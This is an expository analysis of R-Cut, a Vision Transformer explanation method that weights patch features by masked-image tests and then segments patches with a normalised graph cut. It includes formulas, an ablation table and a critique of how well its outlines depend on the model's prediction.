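R-Cut, the method of Niu and colleagues, combines a test of the prediction with a grouping of similar patches.

The first stage takes the patch vectors after the last layer's attention. Each vector in ViT-Base has 768 entries, and each entry, collected from all patches, forms a 14 by 14 map. The method enlarges this map, multiplies the photograph by it, and runs the result through the model. If $p$ is the model's list of class probabilities for the original photograph and $p_i$ the list for the version masked with map $i$, the weight of entry $i$ is their cosine similarity:

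$$w_i=\frac{p_i\cdot p}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

Features whose masks preserve the output get a high weight. This takes 768 extra runs of the model per image.

The classifier doesn't use the patch vectors that supply these masks, because only [CLS] affects the prediction after the last attention step. Only the masked runs test whether the highlighted areas affect the prediction. The formula also compares whole lists of probabilities and doesn't let one choose a class to explain. To explain "cat" in an image that the model labels "dog", one would have to replace $p$ with something like a list that has a 1 for "cat" and 0 elsewhere.

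The second stage builds a graph with a node for every patch. It multiplies each entry of the patch vectors by its weight $w_i$ and connects two patches if the cosine similarity of the results is at least 0.05. Then it looks for the division into groups $I$ and $J$ that minimises the normalised cut:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(I,J)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(I,J)}{\mathrm{sim}(I,V)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(I,J)}{\mathrm{sim}(J,V)} .$$

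Here $\mathrm{cut}(I,J)$ counts the connections between the groups, and $\mathrm{sim}(I,V)$ counts all connections from $I$ to the whole graph, including those inside $I$.

The denominators stop the method from splitting off one odd patch. Suppose an image has 4 object patches that are all connected to each other, 11 background patches that are also all connected to each other, and one odd patch connected to a single background patch. Two connections link the object to the background, so splitting off the odd patch cuts one connection fewer than splitting off the object. But the normalised cut is 0.51 for the odd patch and 0.13 for the object (counting each patch as connected to itself), and the method chooses the lower value, so it splits off the object.

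Checking every possible division would take too long, so Niu and colleagues solve an approximation:

$$(K-e)\,y=\lambda K y,$$

where $e$ is the table of connections and $K$ contains each patch's number of connections on its diagonal. The solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$ gives each patch a value. Patches at or above the mean become foreground and keep their values, and all others become 0. This leaves a choice open. If $y$ is a solution, so is $-y$, which swaps the two sides, so the method needs another rule to decide which side is the object.

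### Does the outline depend on the prediction?

Their ablation includes a version with only the second stage, which groups patches without any information about the class:

| Test | Cut only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, pointing game | 77.11 | 80.09 |
| ImageNet, box IoU | 52.46 | 58.79 |
| ImageNet, highest scores hidden first (higher is better) | 54.37 | 56.91 |
| ImageNet, lowest scores hidden first (lower is better) | 19.86 | 15.69 |
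| Road scenes, pointing game | 73.88 | 74.89 |
| Road scenes, box IoU | 35.33 | 52.67 |

On ImageNet, the cut alone put its brightest point on the object more often than the 2021 class-specific method did for the predicted class (75.50). A method can therefore do well on this test without using the model's prediction. The cut also did slightly better when the highest-scoring pixels were hidden first (54.37 against 53.47), presumably because most ImageNet photographs have one main object and the model's prediction depends on it. A good perturbation score may therefore depend as much on the photographs as on the quality of the explanation.

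The gain from adding the first stage is hard to measure because the scores for both stages in the pointing game and box tests come from explaining the *true* class. For the predicted class, the full method scored 77.11 in the ImageNet pointing game, the same as the cut alone. Either the class weighting added nothing there, or one of the two numbers is a copying error.

The limits of grouping by similarity are clearer in crowded scenes. It can separate a car from the road, but it doesn't identify which of several cars the warning concerns. On the road images, class weighting raised the box IoU from 35.33 to 52.67. Grouping by similarity can also split one object into parts. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the graph cut alone separated a brown desktop from its black drawer.

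R-Cut thus traces the prediction more directly in its first stage, which tests it with masked images, than in its second, which separates patches that look different or are processed differently inside the network. The class affects the cut only through differences between the 768 weights. If all the weights were equal, they would cancel in the cosine similarity, and the outline would be the same as without the first stage.

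The graph cut may put the water around a ship in the discarded group, so it can obscure a model's reliance on that water, as head weights tuned on masks can. Running the model on the photograph with only the discarded group visible tests for this. If the model still predicts "ship" with high confidence, the background was enough to support the prediction, and the map should have included it.
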